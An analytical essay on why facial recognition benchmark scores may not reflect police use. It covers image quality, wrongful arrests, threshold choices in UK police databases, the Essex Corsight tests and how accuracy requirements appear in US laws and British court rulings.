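*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) gives three reasons why benchmark results may not carry over to police work: the test images are too good, the databases are too small and the test subjects do not represent everyone police will scan.

Image quality is the most serious of these problems. Canmetin and colleagues note that NIST has added pictures from service-desk webcams, which make up 14% of its dataset, but that these still bear little resemblance to footage of a crowd. Even a small drop in quality greatly increases errors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the algorithm that missed one in 500 true matches between mugshots missed about one in 30 when it compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk. Kiosk pictures are still easier to match than crowd footage,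 because the person is standing in front of the camera.

Poor images can also produce false matches. Grother showed in his 2026 talk that the false match rate at a given threshold rises when a face is turned away from the camera. Very low resolution can have a similar effect, giving two different people a high similarity score. This weakens one of Baker's reassurances, that software reports only high-probability matches, because a wrong match on a blurred image may also score high.

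NIST's largest test searches 12 million faces, and Canmetin and colleagues warn that accuracy could fall much further when software searches hundreds of millions. Their warning matters for companies such as Clearview AI, which claims to have collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet. It matters less for live police watchlists, which are usually far smaller than NIST's database, so NIST's test is harder than the real task in this one respect.

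Even tests that use street footage can include too few children. Canmetin and colleagues point out that the National Physical Laboratory's study of the software used in London had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although police cameras scan children too. Children's faces also change quickly. In one of Grother's examples, an algorithm had to match people to photographs taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

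In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed more than 100 face datasets from 1976 to 2019 and found that political motives, technical limits and the norms of the time had shaped them. They wanted dataset makers to disclose these influences so that readers could better judge what a test result means outside the test.

A benchmark score may also come from a different product than the one an officer is using. Companies do not have to submit their software to NIST, and Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a separate risk. ITIF sensibly recommends that governments use only the most accurate algorithms, but the accuracy of the best algorithm does not help someone whom police search for with an old one.

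Gerchick and Cagle explain why legally requiring a minimum score, which they call a "magic number", cannot solve these problems. Suppose a law let police use any system with a true positive identification rate (TPIR) above 98%. In some NIST tests, a search counts as successful if the right person appears anywhere in the list of results. Police sometimes ask for hundreds of results, and an officer might pick the wrong one.

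TPIR also does not count false positives. Gerchick and Cagle's example is NEC-2, an algorithm with a TPIR above 98% in some of NIST's tests. In other tests, its false positive rate was more than three times as high for Black men as for white men. ITIF had used the same algorithm to show how well facial recognition could work. It estimated that NEC-2 would have failed to rank the right person first in only about 30 of the 25,102 searches that San Diego police made in 2018. That estimate counts missed matches rather than false ones, so both descriptions of NEC-2 can be true. ITIF also assumed that everyone the police searched for was in the database and that San Diego's images were as good as NIST's. Nobody can check the estimate against what happened, because the police did not track the results.

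Results from real deployments are scarce. The best-known figure comes from an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition in London. Canmetin and colleagues report that the review could confirm only 8 of the system's 42 matches as correct. Critics still cite this figure, but the review dates from 2019 and covers software that is now at least seven years old.

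Even when it was new, the review's figure was consistent with the benchmarks. When few of the people who walk past are on the watchlist, most alerts can be false even if the system has an excellent test score. The figure is more useful as a warning about what officers will experience than as evidence that the laboratory tests were wrong. More recently, in 2024, live facial recognition in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, as a suspect. Police stopped him in a way that Canmetin and colleagues report as "aggressive".

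### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented cases in the United States of police arresting the wrong person after a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of those arrested were Black. Robert Williams was arrested for theft in Detroit in 2020 after police searched for a face from a surveillance camera, and they later blamed the poor quality of the image. In other cases, police had further reasons to doubt the match:

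| Person arrested | Reason to doubt the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacker on video was not | 11 hours |
| Nijeer Parks | Police overlooked evidence that cleared him | 10 days |
| A grandmother in Tennessee | She had never been to North Dakota, where the bank fraud took place | Nearly 6 months |
| Christopher Gatlin | The image showed a partly hidden face in a hood, and police had no corroborating evidence | 17 months |

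The software contributed to each arrest by suggesting an innocent person, which it can do even when it is working as designed. A search without a threshold always returns a list of names, so if the culprit is not in the database, every name is wrong. Grother describes this as a false alarm rate of 100%, which leaves the human reviewer as the only protection against a mistake. A better algorithm would be more likely to rank the culprit first if that person is in the database. If the culprit is absent, it will still return innocent people, and they may resemble the culprit more closely.

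Baker's proposal that officers check each match by eye is therefore important, but a weaker safeguard than he suggests. People are bad at comparing photographs of strangers. In his talk, Grother rated algorithms as far better, especially when the person is tired, untrained, short of time or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. People may do better at ruling someone out from a small detail, such as a mark that appears in only one photograph. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that a human check is not enough, because software tends to fail on the hard cases that people also get wrong.

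Baker also mentions lineups as a familiar protection against false matches, but when software has chosen a suspect for looking like the culprit, a witness may well pick that person for the same reason. Police have sometimes made this worse by prompting witnesses to confirm the match. Independent evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time, is a much better check and would have cleared the woman in Tennessee.

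Baker wrote in 2022 that there had been "very few such cases", and nine is still few compared with the thousands of arrests in New York alone. But nine is a minimum, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that facial recognition was involved and makes it public. Some of the cases involved older software and several involved very bad images, so we can't infer much from them about the accuracy of the best current algorithms. They are still good evidence that one false match can lead to months in jail if the police do not investigate further.

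### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists describes how false matches led staff to confront customers, tell some to leave and search an 11-year-old girl. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced thousands of false matches, and in December 2023 it banned the company for five years from using facial recognition in its stores.

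Some of the blame belongs to the algorithm and the images, and some to the company. False positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. But Rite Aid had also placed the system disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, used low-quality photographs and trained its staff poorly. Grother's talk included a formula that helps to separate these causes:

false matches ≈ Σ pᵢ × Fᵢⱼ × gⱼ, summed over every pair of groups i and j.

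Here pᵢ is the number of people from group i whose faces the system scans, gⱼ is the number of people from group j in the database, and Fᵢⱼ is the rate at which the algorithm falsely matches a person from group i with a person from group j. Only F describes the algorithm. The operator determines p and g by deciding whom to scan and whom to put in the database.

Grother gave an example with two groups, A and B, that the algorithm never confuses with each other:

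| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| People scanned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected false matches | 200 | 8 |

Suppose engineers removed the bias by lowering group A's false match rate to group B's. The expected number of false matches for group A would fall from 200 to 2, a large benefit that supports the defenders' case for better software. But if the operator then put most of its cameras in group A's neighbourhoods and scanned 10,000 people from group A instead of 1,000, the expected number would rise to 20 for group A and stay at 8 for group B. Group A would again have more false matches than group B despite the equal error rates, and a test of the algorithm alone could not detect this disparity.

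Testing before deployment would still have been valuable at Rite Aid. If the company had measured false matches in a few stores, it could have found the problem before its staff began confronting customers.

### Calls for more realistic tests

Canmetin and colleagues want researchers to build benchmarks that resemble real operations, test systems at larger scale and on more diverse groups, and get access to data from real deployments. They also suggest legally binding standards for "sufficient accuracy" in high-stakes uses. These would be improvements, and some of the wrongful arrests show why they are needed. The Security Industry Association also wants more testing, including tests that cover both the software and trained human reviewers.

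All of these proposals are for better reliability evaluations. A test on footage from a rainy street or a crowded stadium would show how often a system misidentifies people in those conditions. If a future system passed, its supporters could repeat the 2020 argument with much stronger evidence, but they would still have no answer for a demonstrator who fears being correctly identified.

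## Who sets the pass mark: thresholds in British police testing

In its tests for British police, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) states which thresholds it considers fair, but the police and the Home Office choose the one officers use. They also decide when to publish the results and how to respond to bad ones. Those decisions mattered greatly in two recent cases, one involving a national database of custody photographs and the other a single county force.

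### The Police National Database

The Police National Database lets officers search about 19 million custody photographs for an unknown person, often using a CCTV still. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test. The software was a 2020 version of a Cognitec product that the company had since updated several times, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out.

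The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in NPL's other tests, searched against about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and false positive identification rate (FPIR) were as follows:

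| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
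| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software now found only 83% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men.

In a retrospective search, a false positive harms someone in the database, not the person in the CCTV still. The person wrongly matched is usually of the same race and sex as the person in the still, and may become a suspect. NPL estimated the race and sex of those wrongly matched if search images had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.70, while White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of the wrong top matches.

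The 100-fold ratio probably overstates the gap in real searches. NPL's test database held about 30,000 images from each of six groups, whereas the real one holds mostly images of the groups police arrest most. If its make-up matches the arrest figures, it has about six times as many images of Black women as the test database and over 80 times as many of white women. The extra images would raise the rates for everybody and narrow the gap.

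### One month at a higher threshold

Police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

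The police have a reasonable case against a high threshold. Most of their search images are worse than NPL's photographs, so correct matches will have lower scores and a high threshold may discard them. Some of those matches would have identified violent offenders. The Home Office also treats every result as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the faces, and the investigator must look for other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

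Whether the reversal was justified depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would lose only 2.4% of correct matches and remove almost all the false ones. Nearly all the lost leads were wrong if CCTV stills behaved the same way, but many may have been right if correct matches on CCTV stills have much lower scores, and the fall from 56% to 14% fits either explanation.

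Scottish figures suggest few leads end in an identification. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2%, although this total includes searches of a second database used in child abuse investigations. The police council could have checked a sample of the lost leads against the investigations' outcomes. The documents Wilding and Boffey describe cite complaints from forces instead.

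The lack of reported wrongful arrests also provides only limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. In early 2026, journalists revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Retrospective facial recognition software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

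The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's summary puts the TPIR at over 99% "at the operational setting used by police". In NPL's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false positives differed greatly by race. According to the Home Office's summary, the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If its 99% figure comes from NPL's table, those circumstances include normal police use.

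### Fourteen months before publication

The Home Office published NPL's findings on 4 December 2025, fourteen months after the police council had reversed the threshold change. At 25,000 searches a month, police ran about 350,000 searches in between. Some of the delay was ordinary. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 and that NPL delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office then took almost eight months to publish the findings. Its own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

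The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the problem only about a week before the results were published. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. When the results came out, the Home Office said that it and the police had acted on them by reissuing training and guidance, updating their equality assessments and buying a new algorithm. The department's summary does not mention that police had adopted a fairer threshold and then abandoned it.

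### The replacement algorithm

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm, from Idemia, "has no statistically significant bias". Lord Hanson's wording was more careful: the system "can be used with" no such bias. The difference matters because NPL found no errors only at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) also gives results outside that range:

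| Threshold | Measure | Everyone | Black women | White women | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | FPIR | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.2% | By age only |
| 7727 | TPIR | 95.0% | 90.2% | 94.3% | By race and sex |

This is a large improvement. Even at a threshold loose enough to give more false positives overall than Cognitec's algorithm did at 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about three times that for white women, rather than 100 times. But the error-free range of thresholds was found using clear photographs, and NPL warns that the threshold may need to change with image quality. There may be no error-free threshold for CCTV stills, in which case police would face the same choice between fewer leads and more false matches as in 2024.

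The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test left the operational settings to be decided later. In December 2025 the department planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026 and expected to bring it into use that year. It is unclear whether police have since switched to it.

### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police has used live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight since August 2024, always at a threshold of 55. According to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a local trial that July recorded no false positives at 45, but the force chose a more cautious setting. Jennings, the detective superintendent who assessed whether the system is fair, also authorises its deployments.

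The force began with little relevant evidence about bias. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that an earlier version of the force's equality assessment relied entirely on tests of other companies' algorithms. In that version, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above". That figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, and has no meaning on Corsight's scale.

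The force then commissioned better evidence from University of Cambridge researchers, who had 188 actors walk past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford in February 2025. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and its detection rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black participants than for white ones, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggested lowering the threshold.

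False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants. If race made no difference, a result this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, and the Cambridge report called it "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Essex Police told the public that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The two statements could both be true if the six errors occurred at thresholds below 55, but the force did not add that qualification.

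Essex Police stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. It publicly attributed the pause to potential bias, but Jennings also records three false alerts in the preceding nine days. One scored 55.19, so a slightly higher threshold would have prevented it. Another involved a side-on picture of a missing child and scored 75.46, far above any threshold the force was considering. Essex Police says on its website that poor-quality images caused all its false alerts, but Jennings describes the file for that picture as more than twice the recommended size. The pause became widely known only in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit of the force.

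The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) got a more favourable result from its 2022 street footage. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It was again best at finding Black men, at 94%, and worst at finding white men, at 86%, but NPL judged that the difference was not statistically significant and that the software was equitable at this setting.

The gap between 89% and 50.7% is large for the same product at the same threshold. NPL's volunteers walked past on bright summer days and were told, among other things, not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge test took place in winter with the force's own equipment, and is probably a better guide to what Essex officers experience. Even in NPL's footage, the detection rate ranged from 84% to 93% between days. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the force's ethics advisers recommended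 asking both research teams to work out together why their results differed. The force describes no such meeting in its published account.

### When better recognition is a burden

A system that recognises Black people better than white people can put Black people at a disadvantage, because people on a police watchlist usually have a reason not to want to be found. Suppose the system detects 58% of wanted Black people and 48% of wanted white people who pass it, which would be consistent with the Cambridge results. If 100 people from each group passed it, all wanted for the same offence, police would have the chance to arrest ten more Black people than white people. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this difference "warrants further investigation".

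The police could reply that nobody has a right to escape arrest, and that the problem is the software's failure to detect the white suspects. This is a good reply for serious offences, and a higher detection rate benefits a missing child. The reply is weaker if police already stop, arrest and watchlist Black people more readily for minor offences, because the software would then add to an existing disparity.

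The force has little information for judging whether its alerts are racially disproportionate. It reviewed its past deployments and found no disparity in alerts or arrests, but it does not routinely record the race of people on its watchlists. If a fifth of alerts concerned Black people, that could be too many, too few or exactly right, depending on what share of the listed people who walked past were Black.

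Lowering the threshold would make the detection of wanted people more equal but put more innocent Black women at risk of a stop. In NPL's test, the gap between Black and white men's detection rates shrank from eight percentage points at a threshold of 55 to five at 45. Over the same range, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women rose from 0.8% to 5.0%, while for white women it stayed at zero. Someone has to decide which effect matters more, since a test can only measure them.

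### Why Essex stayed at 55

Essex Police took its two conflicting studies to Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whose office had helped commission NPL's test. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders. The force could use 51, but the 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

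Those false alarm figures appear to come from NPL's watchlist of 180,000 images, about 90 times as long as a typical Essex list. With a list of 2,000, there would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 passers-by. At the volume of the force's recent deployments, there would be roughly two extra false alerts and one extra correct identification in every five or six deployments. Taylor's advice still looks sensible on this estimate.

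But the force has recorded far fewer false alerts than NPL's rates predict. Among the 2.59 million faces that Jennings says the system had scanned, those rates predict about 50 false alerts, and the force recorded four. One likely reason is that NPL's volunteers included a much larger share of Black people than Essex crowds do, and NPL saw no false alerts for white people at a threshold of 55. If false alerts are this rare in Essex, a threshold of 51 would bring several correct identifications for each extra false alert. NPL also counted thresholds of 50 and even 45 as equitable for a watchlist of 1,800, so the lower threshold that Cambridge suggested could have passed NPL's test too.

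The evidence therefore allowed several settings, and the force kept its original one. It now excludes small images from the watchlist and requires a larger face in the camera picture before the software searches for a match. Corsight says it has reduced the disparity in detection, but it is unclear whether either study tested the updated algorithm.

The force resumed deployments in spring 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reported 173 alerts and 57 arrests from 22 deployments. These are real benefits, but arrests do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed or whether the deployments affected crime in general. Big Brother Watch points out that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime in general.

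Essex Police says on its website that the chance of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", which it equates with fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The force seems to have combined NPL's result for the longest watchlist with its estimate for the shortest. The mistake makes the system sound worse than it is, but it also suggests the force did not fully understand the figures it was using to reassure people.

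### What "no statistically significant bias" can establish

By NPL's standard, a difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the groups are really the same. If a result is not significant, the test did not find convincing evidence of a difference, but the groups may still differ. Such a result is more reassuring when more people took part.

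The precision of NPL's test of the Essex software depends more on the number of volunteers (401) than on the number of walks they made (nearly 4,000), because a person whom the software misses once is likely to be missed again. Only 111 of the volunteers were Black and 168 were white. The software found 90.8% of the Black volunteers and 87.6% of the white ones. Based on NPL's published standard errors, the 95% range for the true gap runs from a detection rate about one percentage point higher for white people to one about seven points higher for Black people. A gap of 15 points is therefore very unlikely, but a gap of five is quite possible.

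The result also depends on the choice of statistical test. NPL compared all six combinations of race and sex at once and found no significant difference. In its published figures, a difference as large as the one between Black men and white men would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Because this pair is the most extreme and was picked after seeing the results, the figure should be corrected for the 15 possible pairs, and a standard correction leaves it close to the 5% significance threshold. Some of the difference may come from the weather or the location, since more Black volunteers took part on the day when the cameras worked best.

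The test's evidence is weakest on false alerts, the errors that matter most to innocent people. NPL acknowledges that the seven recorded at a threshold of 55 are too few to reveal a difference between groups. Its averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of them, on about half of her walks past the cameras. Someone in her position could be stopped repeatedly while a person who looks like her remained on the watchlist. The sample included 60 Black women, too few to show whether cases like hers are rare or common.

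Even if none of 60 women tested has a false match, the true rate among such women could still be as high as 5%. NPL also used the same photographs to find Idemia's error-free range and to report perfect results within it, so new photographs would probably produce some errors.

These tests can still detect severe bias. NPL's sample was easily large enough to reveal the difference between 9.9% and 0.1% in the old database software, and it would very probably have revealed a similar difference in Idemia's software at the recommended settings. Absolute rates matter too. Based on NPL's results, a Black woman has about a one in 12,000 chance of a false alert each time she passes the Essex cameras with a watchlist of 1,800, well below the national guideline of one in 1,000. A police force can reasonably cite that figure, although it is based on very few people.

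NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes a smaller, less informative test easier to pass. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require evidence that the true gap is smaller. If the limit were five percentage points between Black and white people's detection rates, the Essex software would not have passed on NPL's figures, because the true gap could be as large as seven points. NPL would need to recruit more volunteers to find out whether it is below five.

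## How test results become permission in law and purchasing

Laboratory test results help determine whether police can use facial recognition only if a legislature, purchaser or court makes them a condition of use. A performance condition requires the software to work well enough, for example by finding 98% of the people it should find. A purpose condition limits whom police can look for, where, and on what grounds. Once a product is good enough, a performance condition stops restricting its owner, but police must meet a purpose condition each time they switch on the cameras.

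### Scores in American bills and state laws

American legislators began proposing audit requirements in 2019, the year after *Gender Shades* and the ACLU's test of Rekognition. The Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act, a Senate bill, would have required companies that offered the technology online to let independent testers check it for accuracy and bias. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made large companies assess their high-risk automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and deal with any problems they found. Neither bill passed, and neither set a minimum score.

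The federal moratorium bill, which Senator Markey and others introduced in 2020 and revived in September 2026, went further. In its original form, it would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed a law authorizing it. That law would have had to set minimum accuracy rates and address accuracy by gender, skin colour and age. It would also have had to name the permitted users and purposes and protect free speech and due process. A good NIST result alone could not have ended the moratorium.

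Virginia made a minimum test score a condition for police use of facial recognition. In 2021 the state barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, which the legislature gave in 2022. State purchasing officials could accept only software that NIST had evaluated. The algorithm had to achieve at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

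This is the kind of "magic number" that Gerchick and Cagle criticised. The law set no limit on false positives and did not say how small a "minimal" variation had to be. Leading software can also easily reach the 98% mark on good photographs.

Virginia's legislators relied on the score, but they also set limits that would apply even if the software never made a mistake. They listed the purposes for which police could search, barred officers from tracking an identified person through public places in real time, and did not let police use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

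A 2020 Washington State law also combined the two kinds of condition. It required vendors to open their software to independent tests and reduce any serious unfair differences the testers found, and it generally required police to get a warrant for ongoing surveillance. Vendors' support for the bill weakens the idea that the industry accepts only rules about accuracy.

### The case for compulsory testing

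The year after the big technology companies withdrew from the police market, Brookings' *Mandating fairness and accuracy assessments for law enforcement facial recognition systems* argued that NIST should test every system before anyone could sell it for police use. On this view, police can hardly use a tool reasonably without knowing how often it makes mistakes or which groups it fails. Because NIST's tests are voluntary, a police force may be using software that no public laboratory has examined. Published results would also let buyers compare products on the same scale.

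Brookings preferred a national law but suggested that the federal government could start without one by giving facial recognition funding and access to the FBI's database only to police whose software had gone through NIST's tests.

This is a good case for testing, and Brookings does not claim that a NIST assessment is enough to justify deployment. It concedes that critics who call that "much too low a bar" have a point, wants tests to be part of a larger system of protections, and favours keeping existing bans until good rules are in place. But the parts of such a system would not be ready at the same time. NIST already has the images, staff and methods to test software. Rules about suspicion, watchlists and protests require legislators to agree on how much surveillance they will accept, and Congress has yet to pass any for facial recognition. If lawmakers adopted the testing rule first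 and treated it as the "good rules" Brookings wanted, the bans could end before anyone had limited how the technology is used.

The proposal also shows how much the wording of a pass mark matters. Brookings suggests borrowing the 80% rule from US employment law, under which regulators see a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. For facial recognition, accuracy could differ by no more than 20% between groups.

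At a match threshold of 0.80, the old search software in Britain's Police National Database had a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, a roughly hundredfold difference. Expressed as accuracy, the same results become 90.1% and 99.9%, a difference of only about 10%. The software would therefore have passed a rule that compares accuracy between groups, but not one that compares errors.

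Purchasers can set performance conditions without new legislation. In its 2025 consultation on facial recognition, Britain's Home Office said that any algorithm it pays for must undergo independent testing for bias, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. This requirement gives suppliers a strong reason to fix their software, because the department is a large customer. It does not bind a police force that spends its own money, and it leaves open how police will use the software.

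The consultation also reported that recent NPL tests found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at current police settings. Results for the Police National Database, which the Home Office published the same day, show that this cannot have been true of all police software.

### NIST's entry threshold

NIST introduced its own pass mark in October 2026. New participants in its identification tests must first meet a minimum standard in verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

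The threshold determines whose algorithms NIST will test, and a company that falls short can still sell its software wherever the law allows. Under a rule like Virginia's, however, the threshold could indirectly limit deployment, because a developer that NIST turned away could not obtain the required identification score. The threshold may also make the industry look better than it is, because average accuracy will rise if the weakest newcomers no longer appear in the results, even if no product has improved.

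### Bridges and the duty to check for bias

The leading British case began with Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned in 2017 and again in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. The main reasons, as Holgate and Farbey (2026) recount in a later judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, were that the force's policies did not make clear who could be on a watchlist and gave no criteria for where officers could put the cameras. One category on the watchlist was "other persons where intelligence is required".

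The Court of Appeal also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges did not accept the confidentiality of the manufacturer's training data as an excuse. They did not find that the software was biased.

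A police force can correct this failing by commissioning a test. The equality duty covers how a public body makes its decision, so it does not set an acceptable error rate. However, a force that found serious bias and ignored it would probably break the law again.

The government soon treated the problem as solved. It amended the national code of practice on surveillance cameras, partly to reflect the judgment, according to the civil liberties group Liberty (2022). It later told a parliamentary committee that national police guidance now dealt with watchlists and locations, and that independent tests of the algorithms ensured forces met the equality duty, Computer Weekly reported.

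The tests answer the court's question about software bias. They are less convincing proof that police forces fully meet the duty, because bias can also enter through the choice of neighbourhoods and watchlists, which NPL does not examine.

Bridges also argued, unsuccessfully, that scanning him had been a disproportionate interference with his privacy. This point matters more to people who object to surveillance by accurate systems. The Court of Appeal considered the effect negligible for someone who was not on the watchlist and whom police did not stop. It added that the effect did not carry more weight because many other people were scanned too, since the question was one of "judgment not multiplication".

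This reasoning makes it hard to object to facial recognition on the grounds of its scale. Big Brother Watch reports that police scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025. If each scan counts for almost nothing and the effects are not added together, the number of scans can keep growing without ever making a deployment disproportionate. A court could still decide differently about a large permanent network, because the judges in Bridges declined to rule on hypothetical future uses. The Metropolitan Police's own policy is stricter than the ruling on scale, because it requires officers to treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

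### Thompson and Carlo

The second major case reached the High Court in January 2026. Police had stopped one claimant, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the cameras wrongly matched him to his brother. The brother was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail, after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, directs Big Brother Watch and feared that police would use the cameras at protests.

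The case began with an error, but the legal claim did not depend on one. After Thompson and Carlo sued, the Metropolitan Police replaced its policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement. That left a challenge to the new policy. The claimants accepted that police could lawfully use live facial recognition, but argued that the policy gave officers so much discretion, especially over where to put the cameras, that it did not count as "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights.

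The new policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect infrastructure and certain public events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets out who may be on each watchlist. An authorizing officer must consider whether the deployment could discourage people from protesting, and must refuse it if a less intrusive method would work.

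On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They held that the policy's rules on why, whom and where, together with the proportionality requirement, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

The judgment contains much evidence about accuracy. NPL's tests had implied about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000. On the street, between January and early September 2024, the system produced one false alert per 33,435 faces, even though the watchlists had at least 10,000 entries. The force also raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 that July. In the last months of the year it recorded 453 alerts, none of them false.

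The judges cited none of these figures in their reasons for dismissing the claim. The claimants did not dispute NPL's findings, argue that the policy was disproportionate, or bring a claim under the equality duty. Their lawyer suggested that police might place cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found the point "no more than faintly asserted". The judgment therefore shows that a policy can survive a challenge to its clarity if it has detailed written rules. It does not show that good test scores persuaded the court to allow facial recognition.

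The court also refused to admit expert reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, which analysed how much of London the policy let police cover. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the reports as concerning the technology's reach or effectiveness rather than the policy's lawfulness. This distinction is normal in judicial review, where judges decide whether a public body has acted within the law, not the merits of its choices. As a result, the court did not resolve how far the rules restrict police in practice.

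The Metropolitan Police's policy divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner. A hexagon can count as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. About a quarter of the hexagons in each command area would therefore qualify on crime rate alone, however safe the area, and up to half could qualify if different hexagons ranked highest on each measure. Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot, an area that extends into all six neighbouring hexagons.

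Big Brother Watch says Utley's evidence showed that police could use the cameras across the "vast majority" of the city. The court never tested that estimate, but it accepted police evidence that many busy places are not hotspots. Each deployment still needs an officer to judge it proportionate, though that officer belongs to the same police force.

The lawsuit did change who police could put on a watchlist, which an accuracy test could not have done. The earlier policy let them add people for being associates of someone on the list. According to Big Brother Watch, the force removed this and other broad categories when it rewrote the policy.

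Supporters of facial recognition may still cite the ruling on questions it did not decide. William Page, a legal academic, observes on the media law blog Inforrm that the ruling has already strengthened arguments for wider use, although the court did not consider whether the technology was necessary. The judges also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, such as those police had installed in Croydon, south London.

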